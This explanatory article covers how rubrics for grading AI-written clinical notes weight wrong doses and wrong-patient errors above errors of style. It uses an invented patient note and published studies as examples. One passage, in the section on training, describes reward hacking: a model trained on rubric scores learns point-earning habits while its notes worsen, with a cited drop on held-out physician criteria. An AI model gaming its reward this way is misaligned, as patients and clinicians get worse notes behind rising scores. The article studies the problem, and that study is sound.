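# Why clinical scoring rubrics weight accuracy and patient identity errors above style, and what models learn when trained on them

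## How medical text written by language models is graded

A clinical scoring rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points, for grading a medical text. Hospitals and transcription companies have long used them to check the work of people who type up doctors' dictation. Researchers and software makers now apply them to text that language models write. Many of these rubrics take far more points off for a wrong drug or a wrong patient than for clumsy prose. Some developers also train models to score higher on these rubrics, so the point values affect what the models learn to write.

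### Three kinds of text

An AI scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from the audio of a consultation, for the clinician to correct and sign. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) reports that an industry directory listed more than 88 of these products in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months earlier. About 40% of British GPs say they have used one, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) describes two small errors that a reader could not have spotted from the prose alone. One scribe dropped "null" from a test result that read "null demyelination", and the patient was left with a diagnosis of nerve damage. Another replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name.

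Language models also summarise patient records, which is useful when the records are long. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025) notes that one in five patients admitted to hospital arrives with a record about as long as *Moby Dick*. Models also answer medical questions, both from patients worried about a fever and from clinicians choosing a treatment.

Graders check a scribe's note against a recording or transcript of the consultation. Draper and colleagues had actors perform eight consultations, played the same audio to seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025, and compared every note with a transcript that a person had checked. All seven products made errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked 565 notes from three products against full transcripts and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them.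 Wrong medication details and invented patient identities were prominent among the failures. The products had no patient records to draw on, though in a real clinic the record would often supply the name and the date. Excluding invented names and dates lowers the figure to 24.8%.

The natural way to grade a summary is to check it against the patient's record, but researchers have often compared it with a physician's summary for the same patient instead. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split physicians' discharge summaries from 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 separate facts. Only 18.8% had identifiable support in the notes that the summarising model received. The rest may well be true, since a physician writing on the day of discharge knows about decisions and conversations that no earlier note contains.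 But leaving them out is not a failure to summarise, so grading against the physician's summary can penalise a model unfairly.

Answers to medical questions usually can't be checked against a recording or a full patient record, so graders rely on expert opinion. The best-known example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations that OpenAI published with rubrics written by physicians. The rubric for each conversation lists what a good reply should include and avoid.

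### A rubric applied to one note

Take an invented case. Ann Reeve, who is 52, sees her doctor about her blood pressure. The doctor decides, aloud, on 2.5 mg of ramipril once a day. An AI scribe drafts this note:

1. Patient: Joan Reeve, 52.
2. Reason for visit: review of home blood pressure readings.
3. Home readings average 156/94 over two weeks. No headache or chest pain.
4. History: type 2 diabetes. No known drug allergies.
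5. Examination: blood pressure 158/96, pulse 72 and regular.
6. Assessment: hypertension, of which the readings at home they are confirming it.
7. Plan: start ramipril 25 mg once daily.
8. Blood test for kidney function in two weeks, then review.

Line 1 names the wrong woman. Line 7 is missing a decimal point, which makes the dose ten times what the doctor ordered. Line 6 is bad English, but nobody would misread it.

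A rubric for this note could have one criterion for each line. A criterion is an item that the grader marks as met or not met, and its weight is the number of points it is worth. The table shows two versions of the same rubric, one with equal weights and one with unequal weights made up for this example.

| Criterion | Met? | Equal points | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right patient | No | 1 | 5 |
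| Gives the reason for the visit | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the home readings and symptoms | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Records relevant history and allergies | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the examination | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| States the assessment in clear English | No | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the right drug at the right dose | No | 1 | 5 |
| States the follow-up | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **5 of 8** | **5 of 16** |

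With equal points, correcting the dose raises the note's score to 6 of 8, but so does tidying line 6 alone. Unweighted scoring therefore penalizes a tenfold overdose, a stranger's name and an ugly sentence equally. With the weights in the last column, tidying the sentence raises the score from 5 to 6 of 16, while correcting the dose raises it to 10.

Some rubrics count every criterion equally, while others give more weight to the important ones. Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025), in *From Feedback to Checklists*, worked with the scribe maker Abridge on a list of yes-or-no questions for visit notes, where a note's score is the share of questions it passes. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, define a rubric as a set of criteria weighted by clinical importance. Their clinicians wrote a separate rubric for each case, with one to fifteen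 criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, state that factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as stylistic clarity. A sample policy from the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI, 2025) deducts three points for a critical error and one for a noncritical error.

Weighting an error heavily only helps if some criterion catches it. Most of the example questions that Zhou and colleagues print are about whether the note documents something, such as a specific treatment, a follow-up plan, or a reason for each change of medication. If the treatment question is read literally, a note containing "start ramipril 25 mg once daily" would pass it even though the dose is wrong.

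A judge must also decide whether the note meets each criterion. The judge may be a doctor or a professional auditor, but is now very often another language model. Shah and colleagues use a language model, which can give partial credit on a criterion, anywhere from 0 to 1. The note's score is the points earned as a percentage of the points available.

### Word overlap and overall ratings

Before rubrics became common, researchers mostly graded machine-written summaries by counting the words they shared with a reference text. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Summarization Tasks in the Medical Domain* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes ROUGE-L as the standard measure of this type. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and converts its length to a score between 0 and 1.

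Word overlap doesn't account for which words matter. Suppose the reference for Ann Reeve's plan is "start ramipril 2.5 mg once daily", which is six words, counting 2.5 as one. The scribe's wrong version shares five of them in order, while a correct version, "begin 2.5 mg of ramipril every morning", shares only two in order. *FactsR* (2025) gives a similar example of a patient with low blood sugar, in which a summary that gets the condition wrong may still rank higher on word overlap because it repeats more of the reference's phrases.

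In the data of Dua and colleagues, ROUGE-L and a similar measure, BLEU, also tracked a model's agreement with the physician more closely on facts that the notes did not support than on facts that they did. Both measures are therefore a poor guide to how well the model used the notes.

Still, word overlap carries some information. On reports of dental CT scans, *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) found that ROUGE-L and BLEU scores fell as radiologists counted more omissions, with correlations of -0.45 to -0.48. Correlations with incorrect statements were weaker, at -0.32 to -0.36. So these measures can work as a quick first screen for reports that leave things out, but are less useful for catching a wrong dose.

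The other older method is to have a reader rate the whole text from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For clinical notes the usual instrument is the PDQI-9. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* lists its nine items as up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. If a reader gave Ann Reeve's note the lowest mark for accuracy and full marks for the rest, it would score 41 out of 45.

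Draper and colleagues found something similar with a ten-item version that had a maximum score of 50. Five of their seven scribes had median totals of 45.5 or more, even though every scribe made errors and the doctor giving the marks had the recordings. The totals were only weakly related to a separate score based on how serious four other doctors...

judged each error to be. The accuracy item on its own did better.

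Ratings also depend on who gives them. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two readers rated each of 220 emergency department notes on the PDQI-9, and their marks were almost uncorrelated (0.07). A rater with no source to check a note against can only grade how it reads. In *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, three language models rated notes on eight qualities, including accuracy, without any reference. The study describes the marks as reflecting plausibility and language quality. Ann Reeve's note is plausible, and all but one of its lines read well.

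### What people do with the score

The oldest use of rubric scores is auditing. In the procedure described in AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment and Management Best Practices* (2025), a reviewer draws a random sample of documents, compares each one with the original voice file, or with the patient's record if no audio exists, and sends the errors back to whoever wrote the document. Reviewers check every document by new staff before it enters the record. A hospital can audit a scribe product in much the same way.

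Developers and buyers also use scores to compare models. Shah and colleagues ran seven versions of an AI scribe on 823 cases; some of them work for the company that makes it. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%, and most of the gain came with newer underlying models. To test the rubrics, the team had each clinician first pick the best and worst of several notes for a case. It accepted the clinician's rubric only if the judge scored the best note above the worst in every pairing of three repeated runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed.

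Draper and colleagues suggest using the 1-to-5 ratings to compare products and the severity score for audits and safety reviews. They add that neither has a validated pass mark.

The newest use of rubrics is in training. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, and the reward is the number that training is meant to raise. Gunjal and colleagues computed the reward from rubrics. Their policy, a small open model, wrote sixteen answers to each of about 20,000 medical questions. A second model scored each question's answers against a rubric made for that question, and the training algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. On HealthBench, the best version of their method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on overall ratings.

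A rubric score can become a worse measure of quality once a model is trained on it. When an auditor grades a note, the grade has no effect on that note. Staff adapt to the feedback, as intended, but they also know what a dose is for. A model in training has only the reward to guide it, and training strengthens whatever raises that reward. If adding a follow-up line earns points more easily than getting the dose right, the model may learn to add follow-up lines, and its score can rise while its notes get worse. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a model's score on the kind of rubric it had trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

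## Which errors count as severe, and why they cost more than errors of style

Somebody has to choose how many points each kind of mistake costs. Medical transcription offers a well-documented example of how people have done it.

### AHDI's classes and point values

AHDI is a professional association for people who transcribe, edit and check medical records. It developed its first quality standard in 2010 and 2011 because the field lacked a structured way to check its work. Its current toolkit, revised in May 2025, sorts errors into classes and sets a point deduction for each class.

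| Class | Points lost | What belongs in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Errors that could affect safety, care, billing, privacy or a legal case | Wrong patient, wrong drug or dose, left for right, "hyper" for "hypo" |
| Noncritical | 1 | Errors that damage the document but not its meaning or the patient's care | Misspelled drug name, "gate" for "gait" |
| Minor | 0.25 or 0.5 | Errors that affect neither care nor the document's integrity | "There" for "their", a sentence typed twice |
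| Educational feedback | 0 | The same small errors, where an organisation prefers not to charge for them | As for minor errors |

An error is critical if it does at least one of five things:

1. It makes the patient less safe.
2. It alters the patient's care or treatment.
3. It makes coding and billing less accurate.
4. It breaks HIPAA, the US health privacy law, or another regulation.
5. It damages the outcome of a legal case that turns on the medical record.

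Chavis (2018) lists nearly the same five in *Assessing Documentation Quality* and traces them to the toolkit's 2017 edition. Only the first two are about the patient's health. A wrong name on a note's distribution list may not affect anyone's treatment, but the toolkit classifies it as critical because it can send private information to a stranger.

AI scribes can make billing errors that a patient would never notice. Fox and colleagues found notes of telephone consultations in which the scribe had recorded the patient's history as a physical examination, which can't be done by telephone. Such a note could support a charge for work the doctor didn't do. *Documenting Diagnosis* (Miller, Biro and colleagues, 2024) explains that until 2021 the documented examination helped set the fee for an office visit under US Medicare. Clinicians now choose the billing code by the complexity of their decisions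 or the time they spent. An invented examination therefore distorts an American clinic's bills less than it once did, though it is still a false statement about what the doctor did.

### Consequence decides the class

Mistakes that a style guide might well put in one chapter can fall into different classes, depending on what they could lead to. A dangerous abbreviation is a critical error. The best-known example is "U" for "units", which a nurse can misread as a zero and so give ten times the intended dose of insulin. Punctuation that obscures the meaning of a sentence is noncritical, and any other punctuation error is minor.

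Every class of error that lowers the score includes text that a transcriber wrongly adds or leaves out. Garbled speech recognition is a critical error if it could affect care, as when software writes "HIV" for a dictated "HIE" (usually a brain injury from lack of oxygen), and a noncritical error if it couldn't.

The scribe left out a decimal point in Ann Reeve's plan. This is a punctuation error, but it makes the dose wrong, so the rubric deducts 3 points. It would deduct half a point at most for the clumsy sentence in line 6 of her note.

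AHDI doesn't apply this principle consistently. It defines a noncritical error as one that leaves the intended meaning intact, yet its list of these errors includes punctuation that alters the meaning, with "Let's eat Grandma" as the example. Its list of critical errors is also based partly on the type of error. It includes every wrong laboratory value, even a chloride level of 95 typed as 97, which would seldom change what a doctor does.

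Auditors with a stack of documents can't work out the likely consequences of every error, and two auditors who tried would often disagree. A list of mistakes that are usually dangerous is quicker to use and gives more consistent results, though it penalises some errors more heavily than their consequences warrant. AHDI presents its list as a suggestion and expects organisations to differ over what belongs in each class.

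The classes do not depend on who or what made the error, according to Patt King, an AHDI board member whom Chavis interviewed. They therefore apply fairly easily to AI scribes, but they only work if the auditor applies all of them. Dale Kivi, an executive at the documentation company FutureNet, told Chavis that some speech recognition vendors left inserted and omitted text out of their quality scores, although these were the technology's most common failures. Kivi's company had a commercial interest in saying so. Still, a vendor would raise its score much faster by leaving out a whole category than by improving the documents.

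The toolkit also advises transcribers to leave a blank when they can't make out a word, because an accurate report matters more than a complete one. If they guess instead, the sentence reads fluently and nobody thinks to check it with the doctor, as they would if they saw a blank.

### Severity scales made for language models

Most studies of machine-written notes distinguish fabrications from omissions. A fabrication, which many papers call a hallucination, is a statement that the source does not support. An omission is information in the source that the note should include but does not.

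Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured how often hallucinations and omissions in clinical notes are serious. They ran 18 experiments, most of which tried a different prompt or workflow, on sets of 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. GPT-4 wrote the notes, and the team recruited 50 doctors to check them. For each note, two doctors compared every sentence with the transcript to find hallucinations, then looked in the note for every relevant sentence of the transcript to find omissions. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise.

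| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrications | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of fabrications) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Fabrications were more than twice as likely as omissions to be major. Major fabrications appeared most often in the plan, which other people use to decide what to do. About 30% of all fabrications reversed a fact, for example by denying something confirmed in the transcript. If a note contains both the fact and its reversal, a reader can't tell which is right.

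Omissions were so common that they made up 286 of the 370 major errors (77%), so a rubric should not treat them leniently. A rubric that penalized every fabrication heavily but ignored omissions would miss most of the errors that could change care.

The major/minor split also helps evaluators choose between prompts. One revised prompt produced fewer major and minor omissions than the original but slightly more fabrications, most of them minor. Anyone comparing the two only by their number of fabrications would have chosen the original, which was the worse prompt.

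Asgari and colleagues graded the major errors a second time, using a method from medical device certification. This grading combines how often an error occurs, from under 1% of notes to over 90%, with how much harm it could cause. The lowest of the five harm levels covers minor injury or inconvenience to one patient, the second-highest covers the death of one patient, and the highest covers the deaths of several.

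The error rates are dated because they come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Most of the experiments used the same 25 transcripts, and all the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts. But the finding that fabrications are more often serious has some independent support from a hospital system in California.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a short questionnaire that UC Davis Health wrote for a trial of an AI scribe. Physicians in the trial rated 356 draft notes from their own clinics, usually on the day of the visit. They looked for omissions, fabrications, bias, and real remarks that the scribe had misreported or credited to the wrong person. They rated the severity of each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk).

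Omissions were again the most common problem, appearing in 18% of notes, compared with 11.5% for fabrications. The physicians gave one of the top two severity ratings, 4 or 5, to 9 of the 41 fabrications (22%) and 7 of the 64 omissions (11%). This is the same two-to-one pattern, but based on much smaller numbers. In all, 19 notes (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5.

The examples at each level illustrate how little the kind of error settles. Mistakes about medication appear at every level:

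- At 0, the scribe credited a remark about dosage to a parent when the clinician had made it.
- At 1, it left out a supplement that the patient was taking.
- At 2, it recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own.
- At 3, it wrongly stated that the patient was on methadone.
- At 4, it put an improper dose in the plan.
- At 5, it wrongly told the patient to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

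Some of these ratings look debatable. Another physician might well rate the spouse's medication higher than 2, since a later prescriber could act on it. Taylor acknowledges that the ratings were subjective, that nobody had rigorously validated the questionnaire, and that other institutions would need to calibrate it themselves. The physicians were also volunteers who judged their notes from memory, without a recording.

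The score gives each of the four kinds of error 1 point and subtracts 0.2 for each step in its severity rating, so a perfect note scores 4. An error that could cause imminent harm loses a full point, five times as much as a trivial one. A note with one such error and no others still scores 3 out of 4.

### Radiology reports

Radiology reports suit severity weighting because they consist largely of separate findings, and a grader can match each of them against a radiologist's report on the same scan. In *CRIMSON*, a measure for chest X-ray reports, the weight depends on the finding that the model missed or invented. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, set the weights with advice from chest radiologists:

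| Finding | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | Tension pneumothorax (air trapped under pressure around a lung) |
| Changes management, but not urgent | 0.5 | Lung nodule |
| Worth recording, but needs no action | 0.25 | An extra rib in the neck |
| Expected or harmless | 0 | Wear in the spine |

A language model assigns the class, taking into account the patient's age and the reason for the scan. Calcium in the wall of the aorta has a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old but may have a weight of 0.5 in a 25-year-old, because it is unusual at that age.

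The program calculates the score by adding up the credit for correct findings, subtracting the weights of invented ones, and dividing the result by the total weight of the findings in the radiologist's report. A partly correct finding with weight *w* and detail penalties totaling *E* receives a credit of *w* × *w* / (*w* + *E*). The penalty for naming the wrong side of the body is 0.5, so a nodule placed in the wrong lung receives 0.25 out of a possible 0.5, and a tension pneumothorax on the wrong side receives 0.67 out of 1.

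Baharoon and colleagues treat wrong-side errors more leniently than AHDI, which always classes them as critical. They reason that a radiologist will check the draft against the image, and that even a misplaced finding draws attention to the problem. A transcribed document, however, may go straight into the record with only a signature. The two scales can rate the same error differently because they are based on different assumptions about how much checking will follow.

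Baharoon and colleagues tested whether weighting errors by severity brings a score closer to expert opinion, using four sets of 50 chest X-ray reports in which six radiologists had counted the significant errors. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. A plain count of errors reached 0.72 to 0.74, and the weighted count reached 0.77 to 0.80. The gain is modest and the margins of error overlap. The radiologists also counted every significant error equally, so the improvement may come mostly from ignoring trivial errors rather than from grading the serious ones by severity.

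A later measure, *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It sorts findings into four tiers of urgency, adapted from American College of Radiology guidance, and its main score counts the errors above the lowest tier. On a new set of CT reports, this count's agreement with radiologists' counts of significant errors was 0.45, compared with 0.35 for CRIMSON, which was built for chest X-rays. When the count included the lowest tier, agreement fell to 0.38. The two measures differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of graded weights, but a single line between trivial and significant errors evidently contributes much to agreement with radiologists.

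One of those differences is that CRIMSON ignores normal findings. If a doctor orders a scan to check for a blood clot in the lungs and the draft leaves out "no pulmonary embolism", it fails to answer the doctor's only question. Corbière and colleagues put that omission in the top tier. When the scan is for some other purpose, leaving out a routine normal finding carries no penalty.

These measures give style no weight. The prompt for GREEN, an earlier measure, includes an instruction to focus on clinical findings rather than writing style, according to the version reprinted in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026).

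### The arithmetic behind the weights

A simple calculation explains why a wrong dose should cost more than bad grammar. An error does harm only if nobody corrects it, if somebody then acts on it, and if the action hurts the patient. So its expected cost is:

*chance it survives review × chance it then changes care × harm if it does*

The table applies this to two errors in Ann Reeve's note. All the inputs are illustrative, including the harm scale, on which 1 is a wasted phone call and 100 is an emergency admission after a collapse from low blood pressure.

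| | Ramipril 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg | Ungrammatical assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it survives review | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance it then changes care | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Harm if it does | 100 | 10 |
| **Expected cost** | **6** | **0.008** |

The doctor is more likely to leave the bad sentence uncorrected than the wrong dose, but almost nobody would treat Ann Reeve differently because of the bad sentence. The wrong dose also has a fair chance of doing no harm, since 25 mg is above the usual maximum and a pharmacist would probably query it. Even so, the expected harm from the wrong dose is 750 times as great.

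The ratio depends on these guesses. If a misreading of the bad sentence could do as much harm as the overdose, the ratio falls to 75. If it were also ten times as likely to change care, the ratio falls to 7.5. The wrong dose remains the more serious error in both cases. Under AHDI's points, a critical error counts 6 to 12 times as much as a minor one, which is at the low end of this range. Its pass mark makes up some of the difference, because in one of its scoring methods a single critical error fails the whole document.

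The calculation estimates the harm from one error that has already happened. The grader separately measures how often a model makes that error by counting errors across many notes. The risk grid of Asgari and colleagues combines frequency with harm, which suits a decision about whether to release a product. The weight of a single criterion should exclude frequency, or common errors would count twice.

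There is some evidence on the first two inputs, but none of it gives a number for a particular error. On review, Taylor reports that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in their drafts and left 143 of 960 notes unedited, though some of those notes may have needed no changes. *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave 90 physicians twelve minutes to interpret four radiology reports, without mentioning that one contained a sentence that didn't belong. For about half the physicians, the sentence was a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 75% of them noticed it. For the rest, it was a normal eye examination in the middle of a scan report, and only 21.7% noticed it.

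The inserted sentence was harmless, and some physicians may have seen it without writing it down. A doctor checking a dose they chose ten minutes earlier would surely do better. But the gap between the two groups suggests that readers are more likely to miss an error when it sounds like medicine. Language models write fluently, so a wrong dose in their output looks much like a correct one.

How likely an error is to change care depends partly on where it appears in the note. Dai, Huang and colleagues analysed feedback from clinicians who used an AI scribe at a large US health system in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025). The most significant risks they found concerned medication and treatment, the parts of a note that most directly guide what someone does. They add that the absolute size of the risk needs further study.

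### Where the weights come from

The third input, harm, is the least certain. The weights in all of these scales are conventions that experts agreed on or individuals chose, not values derived from records of what happened to patients.

AHDI sets its points "relative to the error's potential adverse consequences", but gives no data on how often those consequences occur. Its references are three magazine articles and a presentation. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, two of the authors scored the clinical impact of the errors. At UC Davis, each physician relied on their own judgement. Baharoon and colleagues consulted radiologists, but offer no measurement showing that an urgent finding matters exactly twice as much as one that can wait.

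The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Harrison.ai, describes a planned measure with six parts, including clinical severity. Each site could adjust how much each part counts to suit its needs. An emergency department might put most weight on catching acute findings, and a cancer clinic on precise comparison with earlier scans.

Harm data would be hard to collect because researchers would have to follow individual errors from the note to the patient, and in most cases somebody corrects the error or it has no effect. Miller and colleagues point out that little is known even about how documentation errors relate to diagnostic errors.

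Expert opinion is a reasonable substitute, but experts disagree most about which errors are significant, and the weights depend on that judgment. Corbière and colleagues had two radiologists read each of 300 CT reports and list the errors. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.69 on the number of errors in a report but only 0.40 on the number of significant errors. The team had planted errors that it intended to be significant, yet the radiologists labeled just 29% of all the errors they logged as significant.

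Readers should be cautious about small differences between weights, because no one can currently say whether a missed nodule deserves 0.5 or 0.4. The broad order of the weights is much more reliable. If a wrong dose is hundreds of times as harmful as a clumsy sentence, an estimate of harm can be badly off and still rank the wrong dose as worse. A developer can test how much the exact values matter by rescoring the same notes with several plausible sets of weights. If the choice of weights changes which model scores better, the comparison depends on someone's opinion of how much each error matters.

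### When style does harm

A serious objection to giving style so little weight is that a note can contain every fact correctly and still fail the reader, because the facts are buried in repetition or scattered in the wrong places. If a doctor misses a recorded allergy for this reason, the doctor is no better off than if the note had omitted it.

*Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* reports that outpatient notes at one academic medical centre became 60% longer between 2009 and 2018. In most specialties, more than half the text of a typical 2018 note repeated the patient's previous note word for word. In intensive care, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, found that trainee doctors' notes grew by 21% between 2017 and 2022, while copied text rose from 42% to 56% of the total. By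 2022, a trainee's daily note on one patient was about three and a half pages long.

Evidence that this hurts patients is more indirect. *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* cites work linking bloated records to safety hazards and to delayed or incorrect decisions. Grattan and colleagues cite studies in which heavy copying was associated with more readmissions and hospital-acquired infections. Those associations are hard to interpret because the sickest patients stay longest and so collect the most copied notes.

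Grattan and colleagues also checked the copied text in 173 of the intensive care notes against orders, test results and medication records. They found at least one error in 86% of the notes, and about three per note on average. Many were plainly clinical, such as a note that described a sedative as on hold while the patient was still receiving it. Yet longer notes did not contain more errors overall. Only outdated statements became more common as the share of copied text rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). Length alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a note is, and a rubric that deducted points for it would often penalise the wrong notes.

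AI scribes don't necessarily make the problem worse. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes written with a scribe in one emergency department were about 690 characters shorter, after adjustment for differences between patients. Scribes may also organise notes better than busy doctors. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes using a version of the PDQI-9, which gives every quality the same weight. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The scribe's notes scored much higher on organisation (4.67 against 3.89 out of 5) and slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83).

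With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. The scoring is still a problem, because tidy headings can outweigh a false statement on such a scale. Giving style more weight would make that more likely. The marks for good organisation may be justified if it helped readers find what they needed, but a rating of "organized" doesn't show whether it did.

It is better to score a flaw of style by its consequences, like any other error. Suppose Ann Reeve's scribe had produced three pages and put the kidney test in the middle of a copied paragraph on page two. Using illustrative figures again, the flaw might survive review 80% of the time and cause a missed test in 5% of those cases, with a harm of 50. Its expected harm is 2, which is a third of that of the wrong dose and 250 times that of the ungrammatical sentence. The rubric should therefore include a criterion such as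 "a reader can find the follow-up test in the plan", weighted to match that harm. A criterion such as "the note is concise" would penalize a harmless extra paragraph as heavily as one that hides the test.

AHDI's classes partly allow for this. A sentence typed twice is a minor error, while template text that doesn't belong in the note can be critical. Jill Devrick of 3M Health Information Systems told Chavis that spelling and formatting errors may damage an organisation's credibility in legal proceedings, even when nobody misunderstands the document. AHDI lets each organisation decide how many small errors a document can contain before they compromise it as a whole.

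This approach has the most trouble with harm that builds up over many notes. *Call me Dr Ishmael* counted the notes available to doctors when a patient arrived in the emergency departments of one large health system. The median rose from 5 in 2006 to 359 in 2022, or about 58,700 words. Each copied paragraph in those notes may have been harmless on the day someone pasted it, and a rubric that grades one note at a time would have deducted few or no points for it. To measure the harm, a hospital would have to test whole records, for instance by timing how long a doctor takes to find a patient's current dose.

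## Why a wrong or invented patient identity is a critical error

A rubric that grades one note at a time can also miss an entirely correct note filed in the wrong patient's record.

Suppose the scribe had drafted Ann Reeve's note perfectly, with the right dose and a readable assessment. The clinic has another patient, Joan Reeve, who is also 52. The doctor has Joan's chart open by mistake, the software copies the name from the open chart, and the doctor signs. The note now begins "Joan Reeve, 52", followed by seven accurate lines about Ann.

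A wrong dose would leave the other seven lines of the note usable, but the wrong patient identity makes nearly every line false. Joan's chart now includes a diagnosis of hypertension, a history of diabetes and a new drug. If she is allergic to penicillin, it also includes a recent statement that she has no known drug allergies.

Ann's chart, meanwhile, has a gap, so the next doctor to open it won't know that she has started ramipril or needs a kidney test in two weeks. Anyone who reads Joan's record, including Joan, can also read about Ann's diabetes. That breaches Ann's privacy even if nobody acts on the information.

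Proofreading won't reveal any of this, because the note is internally consistent. Comparing it with the transcript may not help either. A doctor and a patient who know each other may never say a full name aloud, so a note with the wrong name could still match everything in the recording. The grader needs another source, such as the appointment list or the record number. With only the note and the transcript, the grader can't reliably catch this error, however heavily the rubric weights it.

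The person who produced the information may be no better able to notice the error. In *EMR Entry Error*, a case on the US government patient safety website AHRQ PSNet, someone entered a biopsy result into pathology software under the wrong patient identifier, and the result then went into the hospital's electronic records. The pathologist had never heard of the records system when someone asked about the error in it.

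The mistake is also awkward to correct. Valentina Lichtner explained in a 2016 BMJ blog post that staff may have to leave the wrong data in the record for legal reasons, and can only add a note that someone entered it by mistake.

### Four kinds of identity error

The term "identity error" covers mistakes with very different consequences.

| Error | Example | What a grader needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
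| Note in the wrong chart | Ann's note is in Joan's chart | The appointment list or record number |
| Invented name or sex | Nobody says the patient's name, and the scribe writes "Joan" | The transcript and registration details |
| Fact moved from another person | Ann mentions her mother's penicillin allergy, and the note lists it as Ann's | The transcript |
| Misspelled name | "Anne Reeve" | Registration details |

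AHDI's sample score sheets deduct 3 points for an error in "patient demographics", which covers the wrong patient, the wrong encounter, and a wrong or missing date of service. They deduct 1 point for a misspelled name or a transposed one, such as "Reeve Ann".

The gap follows from AHDI's definitions of the two classes, though AHDI doesn't explain it directly. A reader who sees "Reeve Ann" still knows who the patient is, and the record number still leads to the right chart. The error is noncritical because it slightly damages the document without changing its meaning. A note in the wrong chart can meet all five of AHDI's tests for a critical error at once. It can endanger both patients, change their treatment, cause the wrong person to be billed, break privacy law, and make both charts unreliable in court.

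A small slip in a patient's name can identify the wrong patient. If a clinic has patients called Thomas James and James Thomas, transposing one name produces the other. Deducting 1 point for such a slip makes sense only if something else, such as a date of birth, identifies the right person.

AHDI has no separate item for a fact moved from one person to another. Such an error would probably count as incorrect or inserted text, so its class would depend on its likely effect on care. That seems right, because some misplaced facts do far more damage than others. In one consultation Fox and colleagues examined, a scribe recorded a grandmother's breast cancer as the mother's. Doctors usually give a mother's cancer more weight when they estimate a patient's risk, so the mistake could matter, though less than putting another person's drug on the patient's medication list. A careful proofreader might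 also have caught it, because the note's history section named the correct relative.

### How often ordinary care mixes up patients

Patient mix-ups happened long before AI scribes, and some have been fatal. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient in cardiac arrest who died without intervention because staff had opened another patient's record and followed the do-not-resuscitate order in it. In another case, surgeons removed a healthy kidney from a man who had the same name as the patient due for the operation.

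The best figures on wrong-patient errors cover orders for drugs, tests and scans, because clinicians often notice a wrong order and redo it, which leaves a record. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a computer query that looks for orders a clinician withdraws within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. Researchers telephoned the clinicians and confirmed that 76% of the flagged events were wrong-patient orders.

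The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2723* reports that the query found 5,246 wrong-patient orders in one year at Montefiore Medical Center in New York, or 58 in every 100,000 orders. One in six clinicians placed such an order, and one in 37 hospital patients was the subject of one.

Few of these orders seem to reach the patient. *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors* examined 293,039 orders for scans that use radiation and found 151 for the wrong patient, three of which led to a scan of the wrong person. But the query finds only mistakes that a clinician noticed quickly, so the true share that reached a patient may be higher.

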